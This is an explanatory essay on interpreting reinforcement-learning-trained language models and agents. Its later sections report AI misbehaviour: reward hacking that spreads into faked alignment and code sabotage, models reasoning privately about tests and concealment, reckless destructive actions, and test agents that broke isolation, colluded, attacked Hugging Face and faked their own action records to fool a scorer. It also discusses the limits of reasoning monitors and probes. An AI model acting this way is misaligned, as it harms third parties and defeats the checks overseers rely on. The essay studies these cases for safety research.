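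For each feature $f$, the team measured the drift

$$\Delta_f = \bar a_f(T) - \bar a_f(0)$$

where $\bar a_f(0)$ is the feature's average activation in the starting model and $\bar a_f(T)$ is its average at the last checkpoint. Only about ten features changed substantially. The strengthened ones were active on arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks, the beginnings of new steps and the markers around mathematical notation. The weakened ones were active on the things and units in the problem, and on connecting phrases. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 steps.

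The largest drift rose from 0.013 at layer 6 to 0.060 at layer 27, near the output. Du and colleagues conclude that training makes a small, focused edit in the late layers. It is hard to judge how large these drifts are, because the team also reports drifts of up to 0.81 for single features without explaining the difference in scale. A large drift in a late layer also doesn't show that training mainly changed that layer's weights, since its activations reflect changes in all earlier layers too.

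All the drift measurements come from the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any of its answer. This ensures that every checkpoint receives exactly the same text. But the measurements show the model's state just before it answers, and could miss changes that appear only partway through its reasoning.

The dictionary also leaves about 52% of the variation in the activations unexplained, and training could have changed that part considerably without affecting the list of ten features. This gap is serious because even OpenVLA's far more accurate dictionary made the robot fail.

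### Most of the early gain is format

To earn the reward in this experiment, the model had to get the correct number and put it inside a marker that the grading program could find. In one example, the starting model correctly worked out that the answer was 7 but left out the marker, so it scored nothing. The trained model did essentially the same arithmetic and added the marker.

Du and colleagues therefore scored each model on strict accuracy, which requires a correct answer in the right format; lenient accuracy, which ignores the format; and the share of answers in the right format, correct or not. To test whether the strengthened features cause the improvement, they then added those features' directions to the starting model's activations at several strengths.

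| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Right format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.050 | 0.275 | 0.092 |
| Steered, strength 5 | 0.075 | 0.250 | 0.317 |
| Steered, strength 10 | 0.192 | 0.333 | 0.600 |
| Steered, strength 15 | 0.117 | 0.200 | 0.467 |
| Steered, strength 20 | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.033 |
| After training | 0.175 | 0.308 | 0.533 |

At strength 10, steering matched the trained model. Random directions didn't produce the same peak, so the particular features matter.

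Strict accuracy is roughly lenient accuracy multiplied by the share of answers in the right format, so the gain can be split between the two. A change in format alone would have raised strict accuracy to about 0.147 (0.275 × 0.533), while a change in lenient accuracy alone would have raised it to about 0.028 (0.308 × 0.092). Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from correctly formatting answers that the model could already work out.

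Du and colleagues report in their abstract that steering recovers "around 80%" of the gain from training, but they don't show how they calculated this. Strict accuracy rose by 0.142 with steering and by 0.125 with training, so the share is 114%. It is 115% for the format scores and about 175% for the lenient scores. These percentages are imprecise because the published confidence intervals imply only about 120 test problems, of which the steered model got 23 right under strict scoring and the trained model 21. The steered result is also the best of four steering strengths. The experiment supports the claim that steering can imitate this short training run, but not the 80% figure.

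Prompting gave a similar result on easy problems. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, showing the untrained model a few worked examples raised its accuracy from 0.396 to 0.748, close to the 0.760 it reached through training. Format and a few hints explain much less of the gain on the harder MATH-500 set, where the examples raised accuracy from 0.360 to only 0.452, while training raised it to 0.614.

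### What longer training added

Du and colleagues traced the training run's apparent plateau to their settings, which had gradually reduced the learning rate. When they continued for 2,000 steps at a constant rate, lenient accuracy reached 0.408, up from 0.300 before any training, and 98.3% of answers were in the right format. The gain in lenient accuracy suggests that the model also became somewhat better at solving the problems. Some of the gain could still come from how answers are presented, because the lenient grader takes the last number in the text when an answer has no marker, and that number may not be the model's answer.

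To find out whether training had made new problems solvable, the team tested Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model pretrained for mathematics. They found 29 GSM8K problems that the model got wrong when it always chose the most likely token but got right after training. They then let the original model try each problem 64 times with some randomness. On average, 23.5% of tries succeeded, and the model solved all 29 problems at least once.

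In these cases, training made existing solutions more reliable. But the problems were easy, and the algorithm makes this outcome likely because the model learns most from problems it sometimes solves. The result doesn't rule out new abilities on problems where success is much rarer.

Other results suggest that reasoning is harder to reproduce than format. The trained model needs a certain set of features for arithmetic. Removing them lowered lenient accuracy on GSM8K from 0.358 to 0.242, while removing a set of format features made almost no difference. Holding the arithmetic features at a high value in the untrained model raised accuracy by only 0.06, compared with about 0.34 from training. These features stay active as the trained model writes but fade in the untrained model. Whatever training did to sustain them takes effect during the answer, which the drift measurements didn't cover.

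Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct had already learned to follow instructions, so the experiment provides little evidence about how reinforcement learning first changes a purely pretrained model. Du and colleagues found the same strengthening of format features in models with three and seven billion parameters, but their tests of whether those features had any causal effect were inconclusive at these sizes. They also designed an artificial task to test whether reinforcement learning can create new features, but report no results from it.

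### How many weights change

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights of published models before and after reinforcement learning. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights stayed the same. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, only 6% to 15% stayed the same. The weights that reinforcement learning changed were spread fairly evenly through the layers. This is compatible with feature drift near the output, because small changes in every layer can add up by the last layers.

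These percentages depend on what counts as a change. Many developers store weights in bfloat16, a format that keeps only two or three significant digits. The next number it can store after 1 is about 1.008, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 has no effect after rounding. Mukherjee and colleagues also ignored any difference below 0.00001, so a weight of 0.0001 could change by 5% and still count as unchanged.

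*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with a measure adapted to the format and found that between 36% and 92% of weights stayed the same after reinforcement learning. Most of this apparent stability disappeared at a higher learning rate. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of rounding directly. In a model with 30 billion parameters, about 99.4% of the bfloat16 weights stayed the same in a typical update, while about 99.5% of the more precise copies used in training changed.

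The visible changes keep appearing in similar places, which rounding alone doesn't explain. Zhu and colleagues compared five models that different teams had trained from the same starting weights, with different data and algorithms. In one layer's query weights, the sets of changed positions overlapped by an average of 0.58, compared with 0.43 expected by chance. Zhu and colleagues argue that the updates are small because training keeps each new policy close to the last one, and that the pretrained network's structure steers the updates away from its most influential directions.

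Longer training may weaken the pattern. Of the same five models, the two from a project on prolonged training kept only 38.4% and 36.3% of their weights, while the other three kept between 45.5% and 53.8%. One of the two had trained for more than 3,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instructions, so the variety of the data may also have contributed.

The number of weights changed in a network is a poor measure of how much its computation has changed. The Sokoban agent solved much larger levels after researchers adjusted only the weights that maintain its memory. Training could also slightly change most of a network's weights without creating any new features.

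### What the base model already contains

A more direct approach is to test whether a base model can reason like its trained version when something else guides it. To test this, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) built hybrids from nine pairs of models in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*.

For each pair, they trained a small sparse autoencoder on the reasoning model's activations, averaged over each sentence. The autoencoder sorted sentences into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each category, they found a direction that pushes the base model towards that behaviour. In the hybrid, the base model writes the answer. Wherever the two models would choose different tokens, the reasoning model's activations determine the category, and the hybrid adds the matching direction to the base model's activations.

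The table gives the share of the accuracy gap between the base model and the reasoning model that the hybrid closed.

| Reasoning model | Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Other competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 0.5B | RL only | 83.0% | 95.3% | 107.4% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | RL only | 71.3% | 82.7% | 88.3% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | RL only | 87.8% | 49.7% | 49.1% |
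| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | RL only | 93.6% | 59.8% | 49.2% |
| R1-Distill 32B | Imitation only | 31.8% | 14.8% | 12.5% |
| QwQ-32B | Imitation, then RL | 29.1% | 14.3% | 16.3% |

The average was about 76% for the four models trained only with reinforcement learning and 11% for four models that learned by imitating a stronger model's reasoning. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use behaviours it already has, while imitation can teach it new ones.

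Control experiments support part of this. In two of the pairs trained only with reinforcement learning, the full method closed about 77% of the gap. Choosing a random category reduced this to between 20% and 28%, and using random directions made the hybrid worse than the base model. The hybrid also steered only 5% to 12% of tokens, which leaves little room for steering to supply the answers. But it needs the reasoning model running throughout to detect disagreements and choose the category, so much of the skill may lie in knowing when to intervene.

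On the harder problems, the hybrids closed most of the gap for the two smaller models but only about half of it for the two larger ones, a trend that the average obscures. The remaining half could come from new mechanisms, or from behaviour that a handful of directions cannot capture. Venhoff and colleagues likewise caution that their low scores for imitation might reflect the limits of their method.

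QwQ-32B may be the most relevant model in the table. According to Mukherjee and colleagues, most of the models they studied also went through supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. QwQ-32B's low scores don't identify which stage caused them, but they show that a result for reinforcement learning alone may not apply to a model trained in several stages.

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that steering a reasoning model along a direction found in its base model made it backtrack, meaning that it broke off and tried another approach. Steering the base model along the same direction did not make it backtrack. Ward and colleagues infer that training had connected an existing representation to a new behaviour. A dictionary of features made for the base model might therefore contain the right feature under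 a name that no longer describes its effect. However, the study covered only one model, which had learned its reasoning by imitation rather than reinforcement learning. The direction also poorly predicted when the model would backtrack without steering.

Researchers can search more broadly with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once to show which features they share and which belong to only one. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) found that a base model and its reasoning version had most features in common. But some features found only in the reasoning model made the token "wait", which often introduces second thoughts, noticeably more likely, and others made it noticeably less likely.

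*Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) claims to trace a model's ability to use software tools, which it learned through reinforcement learning, to a single crosscoder feature. But when the crosscoder's reconstructions replaced the model's own activations, the share of correct tool calls rose from 19% to an average of 50.1%. This is a reason for caution, because the reconstructions changed the behaviour they were meant to explain.

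### Eliciting abilities or creating them

Researchers who study behaviour disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds abilities. Du and colleagues cite Yue and colleagues, who found that the training makes a base model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach, without extending the range of problems it can solve. They also cite Liu and colleagues, who report that prolonged training can extend that range, and Wen and colleagues, who argue that training does encourage correct reasoning.

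Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. A problem might have three difficult steps, each of which the base model gets right 10% of the time. The model would then solve the whole problem once in 1,000 tries, so 64 tries would have only a 6% chance of including a correct answer. Training on easier problems might raise each step to 90%, and the model would then solve the original one 73% of the time. Researchers who tested the base model with 64 tries would probably classify this as a new ability. With 10,000 tries, they would almost certainly find that the base model already had it. Training might have made the network use its existing features more reliably without adding new ones.

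This also shows how a reward can change a model a great deal even though it only strengthens what the model has already tried. Each improvement makes new answers likely enough to appear in the next group, where training can strengthen them too. The Sokoban agent started with random weights, and training built its path channels and its way of extending plans rather than merely eliciting them. Language models start from a much better position, and researchers disagree about how far reinforcement learning moves them from it.

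The internal evidence that training creates new abilities is indirect. The models from the prolonged project kept the fewest weights, and 2,000 further steps improved lenient accuracy in the model of Du and colleagues. Steering their arithmetic features also failed to reproduce the effect of training. The shared features, the hybrids' success on easier problems and the 29 problems that the base model could already solve are evidence against new abilities. On this evidence, short training mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, and the effect of long training is unresolved. Du and colleagues think that sustained training can modestly improve reasoning.

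### What carries over to trained models

Whichever side is right, activation patching, probes and the software for both work on a transformer after reinforcement learning as they did before, though a feature dictionary trained before it may not.

Many published dictionaries were built from models that had not yet had this kind of training. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides sparse autoencoders for seven Qwen models, six of them base versions. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) covers instruction-tuned Qwen3 models because they are closer to what people use. But it trains its autoencoders on ordinary web text, which may contain few examples of a model checking its own work.

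Researchers can test whether the base model's dictionary still fits after reinforcement learning by running the trained model on the dictionary's reconstructions and counting how many problems it still solves, as robot researchers did with OpenVLA. Du and colleagues' results don't settle this, because their dictionary was trained on every checkpoint.

If the old dictionary fails, researchers can train a new one. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses 100 million pairs of activations to compare GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, two open reasoning models from different developers. Other researchers have used dictionaries during a model's training. *SAEPO* (2026) compares the features active in correct and incorrect answers to the same question, then uses the differences to decide which tokens should get more credit. The method improved average accuracy on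 mathematics and code in tests with three language models.

Someone who wants to explain a reasoning model is in a very different position from someone who wants to explain a new maze agent. A large change inside the reasoning model would make existing feature names unreliable and require expensive retraining, but researchers would still have the transformer, the readable output and the shared software. Learning from reward does not by itself recreate the interpretability lag, at least for a model that answers one question at a time.

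Evidence from the largest models concerns weights rather than features. Mukherjee and colleagues found that 86.0% of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's weights were unchanged after more than 8,000 steps, by the measure that Zhu and colleagues later criticised. The other 14% is about 94 billion of the model's 671 billion weights. Hu and colleagues found that at least 98% of bfloat16 weights stayed the same at each update in models of up to 671 billion parameters, but small updates can accumulate over thousands of steps.

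The largest hybrid has 32 billion parameters, and the causal tests of Du and colleagues gave clear results only at 1.5 billion. Nobody can safely extrapolate from these results to a frontier model trained for much longer on more varied tasks. Repeating the comparison would require the weights from before and after reinforcement learning, which developers of closed models do not publish.

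## Language-model agents that act over many steps

The reasoning models in the previous section worked only on their own text. Such a model becomes a language-model agent when it can use a browser or a command line. It writes an action, and software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads before acting again.

When a language model acts in an environment such as the web, the transition probabilities in the trajectory formula are no longer all 1, because a page may load, fail or change. Anyone who tries to explain a transcript therefore again has to separate the effects of the policy from those of the environment. Researchers still have the advantage that the agent's input at any step is mostly text, so they can save it, edit a line and run the model on it again.

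### Web actions that do not exist

*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* examines in detail one simple failure, in which an agent chooses an action that is not available. At each step, the researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion parameters, a simplified version of a live web page and a list of available actions, and told it to choose from the list. They called any action not on the list hallucinated, so a program could label every action. In one task, to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the site of the car dealer CarMax, the model tried to type into a search box that was not on the list, when it could have clicked the "Shop" link. Over 300 episodes, it took 2,071 actions and hallucinated 32.6% of them.

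The researchers did not train the model on these tasks, so the study tests how acting over several steps affects interpretability, separately from the effect of learning to act from reward.

The logit lens, which reads out the words favoured at each layer, showed that hallucinated actions converged on generic labels such as "Search", "Find" and "Explore" in the last quarter of the network, while valid ones converged on words from the page. "Search" commonly appeared in Chinese a few layers before it appeared in English. The model seems to choose an action that websites normally offer, whether or not the current one does.

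The team then trained linear probes to predict hallucinations from the activations. At the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, a probe at layer 18 had an AUC of 0.80, meaning it would rank a random hallucinated action above a random valid one 80% of the time. The team takes this as a sign that the model has already selected its action. But hallucinations are more likely on some pages than others, so a probe that recognised pages without a search box would predict many of them even if the model had not yet selected an action. A comparison probe trained only on the page's text, like the board probes in the Sokoban work, would help separate the two explanations.

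Steering gave better evidence that the probe's direction matters. The team pushed the activations along a direction from layer 17 at the point where the model starts to name a page element. This turned up to 85% of hallucinated actions into valid ones, but also turned 7% of valid actions into hallucinated ones. At these rates, 1,000 actions with the original mix would include about 96 hallucinations instead of 326. "Valid" means only that an action is on the list, so these figures do not measure how many more tasks the agent would finish.

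Both the probe and the steering also became much less effective when the team presented the same actions as a numbered list instead of in JSON, a standard data format. The direction therefore represents something about the format as well as the mistake.

Finding the parts of the network responsible was harder still. Amplifying single feed-forward layers or adding noise to single attention heads made the model hallucinate, but the hallucinations were broken strings of characters instead of plausible requests for a search box. The team then changed several parts together.

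| Intervention | Hallucinated actions fixed | Valid actions broken |
|---|---|---|
| Steering along the probe's direction, layer 17 | 85% | 7% |
| Amplifying all attention heads in layer 22, halving feed-forward layers 22 to 24 | 8.9% | 2.4% |
| The same, with the heads in layer 27 also amplified | 5.9% | 27.6% |
| Amplifying the ten heads with the largest causal effect, halving feed-forward layers 13, 15 and 24 | 4.4% | 3.5% |

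Even the best combination of heads and layers found in an extensive search would fix about 29 actions in 1,000 and break about 16.

The team also asked which part of the prompt led the model to write "Search". Adding noise to the action list cut the probability of that word to 0.325, while adding noise to the task description left it at 0.672. The list matters, but the team could not tell which of its properties led to the mistake. In a standard language-model example, replacing "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum" changes the model's answer from Paris to Rome, but there is no equally obvious replacement to make in a page full of links.

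The agent's history made the problem worse. In half of the steps with a valid action, the agent had already used the same page element. When noise hid that element in the list, the model could still copy it from the record of its past actions.

To make matched pairs of runs for activation patching, the researchers deleted the agent's chosen action from the list and ran the agent again. Only 38% of these deletions led to a hallucination. One step later, the original and altered runs chose the same action 28.1% of the time, and the pages they had reached shared only about half their words.

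A ready-made sparse autoencoder did not help either. The features that differed most between hallucinated and valid actions mostly promoted words unrelated to the mistake. The team suggests that dictionaries trained on ordinary text lack features that matter only when a model acts, such as keeping track of a goal. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from one layer.

The paper attributes these problems to properties of agents, including inputs that change at every step and decisions that form before the step where they become visible. Some of the problems may have more to do with long, untidy prompts. A model picking a link from a long list just once might be equally hard to interpret, but the study does not include that comparison. Two of the problems result more clearly from acting over many steps: the history gives the model another source for its choice, and runs diverge after one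 action is changed.

Divergence is a minor problem when explaining a single decision, because the saved prompt for that step is enough, but a major one when explaining why a task failed after 30 steps. *Transparency in Agentic AI* (2026), by Raza, Radwan and colleagues, proposes benchmarks for which researchers know in advance what triggered each failure, so that they can check an explanation against the answer. The paper also finds significant gaps in methods for interpreting tool use, memory and multi-agent systems.

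### Reward hacking that spreads

Many language-model agents also learn from reward, and they can score highly without doing the intended task, which is called reward hacking. In a coding environment that rewards passing tests, for example, a model can make the test software report success without fixing its program.

In November 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a study of what else a model learns when it learns reward hacking. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about possible hacks, either through extra training documents or in the prompt. They then trained it with reinforcement learning in coding environments from Anthropic's production training. The model learned to hack, and it also began to misbehave in ways that training had not rewarded. It faked agreement with its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage code.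 Safety training on chat-style prompts then made it behave well in chat-style tests, but it still misbehaved in tasks where it acted as an agent.

In one experiment, when the training prompt described hacking as acceptable, the model still learned to hack, but the hacking no longer spread to other misbehaviour. The spread therefore seems to depend on what the hack meant in context. Perhaps training normally strengthens a general representation of breaking rules, and the altered prompt prevents this because no rule is being broken.

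The study relies mainly on the models' behaviour and written reasoning, so it doesn't identify such a representation. Researchers could look for one by training a single dictionary on checkpoints from before and after the hacking began, as Du and colleagues did for mathematics training. If they found a candidate feature, suppressing it should stop the wider misbehaviour while leaving the hacking in place.

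### What system cards report from inside

Outsiders can't run this kind of experiment on closed frontier models, so they depend on system cards, in which developers describe a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5 has sections on monitoring features related to deception and on inhibiting the model's representations of being tested.

Inhibition resembles subtracting the cheese vector in the maze network. Researchers find a direction in the activations that represents being in a test, weaken it and repeat the safety tests. If the model then behaves worse, some of its good behaviour probably depended on recognising the test. Under this treatment, deceptive behaviour rose more sharply in Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, than in any earlier generation. The result needs a control, because weakening a direction also disturbs anything else it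 represents, and the web agent's probe shows that a direction can easily represent something unintended.

The card for Claude Mythos Preview, also from April 2026, describes a wider set of methods. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a page in a third-party summary of the card, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. Anthropic used a snapshot from post-training, the stage after pretraining, so it did not have to rely on a dictionary built for the base model. The researchers used gradients to estimate which features most influenced an output. The features have names such as "security bypass", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". *Section 4b*, another part of the summary, covers the monitoring of features for reward hacking and deception in reinforcement learning transcripts.

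These methods detected reasoning that the model had not written down. *Section 4a* reports that in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural audits, the model privately considered that it might be in a test. Occasionally its activations also indicated reasoning about how a grader would score its work, including attempts at concealment, when none of this appeared in its written reasoning.

Anthropic reports in its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. Features alone are weak evidence of awareness. A feature for rule-breaking may be active because the transcript describes rule-breaking, and it may not affect the model's actions, just as the robot policy π0.5 represented instructions that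 it did not follow. Researchers would need to strengthen or weaken the feature to test whether it affects what the model does.

White-box evidence of this kind also competes with weaker evidence that is easier to collect. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of another of Anthropic's cards, argues that monitoring written reasoning misses anything the model doesn't write down, and that the card underestimates how often the model recognises tests. It adds that most of the evaluators came from the same family of models, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. It concludes that some of the card's verdicts are too confident, not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

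Internal analysis does not yet seem to determine Anthropic's overall risk assessments. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) repeated an earlier assessment that Claude Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk. By September, in the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from very low to low. It attributed the change to uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations, not to a finding from the models' activations.

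### The Hugging Face incident as a test of explanation

The best-known of these incidents took place in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spend six days on its premises. METR published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

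About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could complete in the intended way, a problem that the test's creators estimate affects 30% to 40% of its target programs. The agents therefore looked for ways to pass without a real solution. METR judged that the agents seemed to attack mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

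That judgement is based on text, since METR's main sources were more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and raw written reasoning. These sources contain no activations. The investigators also could not question the main model, an unreleased research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access.

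To study motives, METR used AI agents to analyse the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its peak hour. The analysis tagged each of the 100 with every motive it appeared to express.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its source code or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts from a private dataset | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
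| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These counts don't establish a main motive by themselves, because at least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both of the first two tags, and METR did not have time to check the tags in detail. But METR notes that many agents were already very confident their task was impossible, so looking for a legitimate solution would be a poor reason to attack anyone.

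The agents' actions also support METR's interpretation. The agents had worked out the answers they needed to submit, but according to their written reasoning, the scorer would also read their transcripts to see how they had obtained the answers. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers. Hundreds of them instead spent days trying to defeat this nonexistent check, which is hard to explain unless something like the belief expressed in their reasoning was guiding them.

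The transcripts are not entirely reliable, however, because in at least 96 of them agents had faked the results of some of their own actions, apparently as small tests of how to deceive the scorer. The agents made little apparent effort to disguise their written reasoning. METR is not sure why, but suggests that reinforcement learning may have taught them that they need not hide it from scorers, because OpenAI tries to avoid training on that reasoning. In this incident, the reasoning may therefore have been more reliable than parts of the record of actions.

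METR also had to rely on an unreliable model to read the transcripts. Many ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a released OpenAI model that had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR did not notice the model lying, but is not confident that the investigators would have noticed.

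Activations could help where the text leaves more than one explanation open. One researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. An agent might therefore have joined the attack because it treated the messages as instructions, or because it expected to learn something useful for its own task. It would take the same action either way, and might write a similar justification. Someone with the model's weights could replay a transcript up to the point where the agent joined, suppress any features that mark a message as an instruction, and see whether the agent still joins. Running the model over the saved text reproduces the activations, except where the transcript has gaps, so nobody needs to have saved them during the incident.

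Even a complete account of one agent would not explain the attack, because each agent's environment included all the others. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined the attack, most of them after others had reported progress. The transition probabilities in the trajectory formula for one agent therefore depended on the policies of hundreds of others. The same network might have done nothing unusual if it had been given a solvable task and no messages to read.

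METR's investigation did not cover how training produced this behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal to check, after such incidents, whether the behaviour can be traced to specific reinforcement learning runs and whether it emerged suddenly. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. OpenAI has said that its agents were already using unsanctioned message boards during training in May, so checkpoints from around that time, if OpenAI kept them, would be a good place to start.

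### How far to trust written reasoning

Investigators learned a great deal about the Hugging Face incident from written reasoning, and there is reason to expect this in long tasks. A model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces each token, so an agent that works for days has to write down much of what it will need later. But the text can omit things that influence an action, such as Mythos Preview's unwritten suspicion that it was being tested. Barez and colleagues also argue that safety measures based on behaviour are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. Written reasoning is vulnerable to the same problem because it is an output of the model.

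In September 2026 OpenAI said that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, is harder to monitor. This makes evidence from the model's internals more valuable. Suppose a monitor reading the text catches 90 of 100 harmful plans, and a probe on the activations catches half of those the monitor misses, which is five more. If the reasoning becomes harder to read and the monitor catches only 60, the same probe catches 20 more. The benefit is smaller if the monitor and the probe tend to miss the same plans.

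Long tasks also require very accurate probes. If a probe raises a false alarm on 0.1% of steps, independently, a harmless run of 1,000 steps has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. The probe that predicted the web agent's hallucinations before the agent wrote anything is far less accurate than that.

Researchers also need a way to check what a probe detects. They might train a probe for suspicion of being tested on transcripts in which the model writes that it suspects a test, then apply it to transcripts in which the model writes nothing about tests. Those transcripts may also differ in other ways, and the web agent's probe failed after only a change in list format. Reasoning that is harder to read also provides fewer reliable labels for training a probe. Researchers would then have to rely more on interventions, which test whether a representation changes what the agent does, even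 if the agent never wrote about it.

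## Whether agents deserve more interpretability work

Researchers had an obvious reason to study the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and they have never had a comparable reason to study a maze agent. Much of the interpretability gap may reflect what people think is worth explaining. If so, anyone arguing for more work on reward-trained agents has to identify something that researchers could not learn as easily from language models.

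### Where the effort goes

People who lead interpretability research say they choose problems for their bearing on frontier models. In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues explain that their team has stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and now looks for problems whose solution would help make very capable AI safe. They call on researchers in companies and universities to do the same. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that interpretability must move fast because AI is already ahead of it and still advancing quickly. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* similarly proposes that the whole field judge research by what its explanations let people do, as well as by how well they explain.

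Laboratories also influence what newcomers study. The Google DeepMind team supervises projects in MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, and the examples it works through, on fine-tuning, reasoning and hallucination, all concern language models. Newcomers also have practical reasons to prefer language models. In *200 COP in MI*, his December 2022 list of open problems, Nanda warned that reinforcement learning was plausibly a bad starter project because it adds complications and has less prior work to build on.

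Interpretability research on agents and on language models competes for the time of some of the same people. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reviews what the field might prioritise. Its co-authors include Tom McGrath, who studied AlphaZero; Joseph Bloom, who studied decision transformers; and Daniel Murfet, who worked on the gridworld mouse. Funding is harder to trace. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public funder, paid for the susceptibility study by Elliott and colleagues, which shows that work on agents can get funding but not how much it gets.

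All this supports the view that the interpretability of agents lags partly because fewer people choose to work on it. It is weaker evidence about hiring and budgets, since these statements describe only researchers' preferences.

### Nanda's case for agents

Three years before the DeepMind team changed direction, Nanda argued in *200 COP in MI* for more work on agents, because he thought human-level AI would probably involve a good deal of reinforcement learning. He also thought that training very capable systems to find creative ways of earning reward was particularly likely to make them dangerous. For instance, they might learn to seek power or deceive people to achieve their goals.

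Much of the discussion of such risks was speculative or relied on how models behaved. Nanda wanted researchers to look inside a network that had learned from reward and find out whether it represented a goal, whether it formed plans, and whether it modelled its environment or relied on many rules of thumb. He also wondered what happens in a network's circuits when it explores and discovers a better strategy.

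The forecast has held up well, but mainly because developers train language models further with reinforcement learning. Nanda had allowed for this, and four of his problems concern language models trained on human feedback. His case for small agents also depends on a premise that nobody had tested in 2022, that a network trained from scratch on a game forms goals and plans in much the same way as one first trained on a large part of the internet.

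Nanda, who worked on language models, called his views "fairly uninformed takes" and said he had seen little work on agents. He expected the usual techniques to apply, since an agent's policy is a neural network like any other, but he also expected agents to be harder to reverse-engineer than ordinary networks. He advised choosing a task with few possible actions, training the smallest network that could do it, and looking for two similar situations in which the agent acts differently. He guessed, without much confidence, that small transformers would be the easiest agents to understand, but the agent that researchers have since explained best, the Sokoban player, is a convolutional network with a memory.

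### What became of the problem list

The list contains 21 numbered problems, which Nanda graded from A (easiest) to D (hardest). In the last, readers choose their own problem, so the table compares only the other 20 with the studies described so far. "No match" means that none of those studies fits the problem, though somebody else may have solved it.

| Problem | Grade | Later work |
|---|---|---|
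| 8.1 and 8.4: repeat the AlphaZero analysis on Leela, and find how a feature is computed | B–C, D | Jenner and colleagues and Cruz found look-ahead, but not the full algorithm |
| 8.2 and 8.3: a Go network, and a small AlphaZero for a simple game | C–D | Studies of networks that play Go and Hex |
| 8.5: explain a case of goal misgeneralisation | B–C | Mini and colleagues found channels that track the cheese, but not how the mouse chooses between goals |
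| 8.6: two tiny gridworld networks with misgeneralised goals | B | No match |
| 8.7: predict CoinRun's misgeneralisation from inside the network | C | No match |
| 8.8: a decision transformer | B–C | Bloom's library for small gridworld models |
| 8.9: a transformer that learns new tasks from a record of past moves | B–C | No match |
| 8.10 and 8.11: a language model trained on human feedback, and its circuits for planning | D, C | An exploratory analysis in April 2023; no match for planning |
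| 8.12 and 8.13: a reward model, and a toy model trained on feedback | C, D | No match |
| 8.14: look for planning in a small agent of the kind Guez and colleagues trained | C | Bush and colleagues read and changed its plans; Taufeeque and colleagues traced them to the weights |
| 8.15 and 8.20: a gridworld agent, and its development during training | B, B–D | Elliott and colleagues found stages of development, but not circuits |
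| 8.16 to 8.18: a standard control task, an Atari game, and agents trained by Q-learning | B to D | Mostly tests of behaviour |
| 8.19: train a copy of an agent and compare circuits | B–D | No match |

The Sokoban work shows that at least one of these problems was tractable. Less than three years after Nanda posed his question, researchers had described how particular weights extend a plan. A July 2024 post about the Sokoban agent links to *200 COP in MI*.

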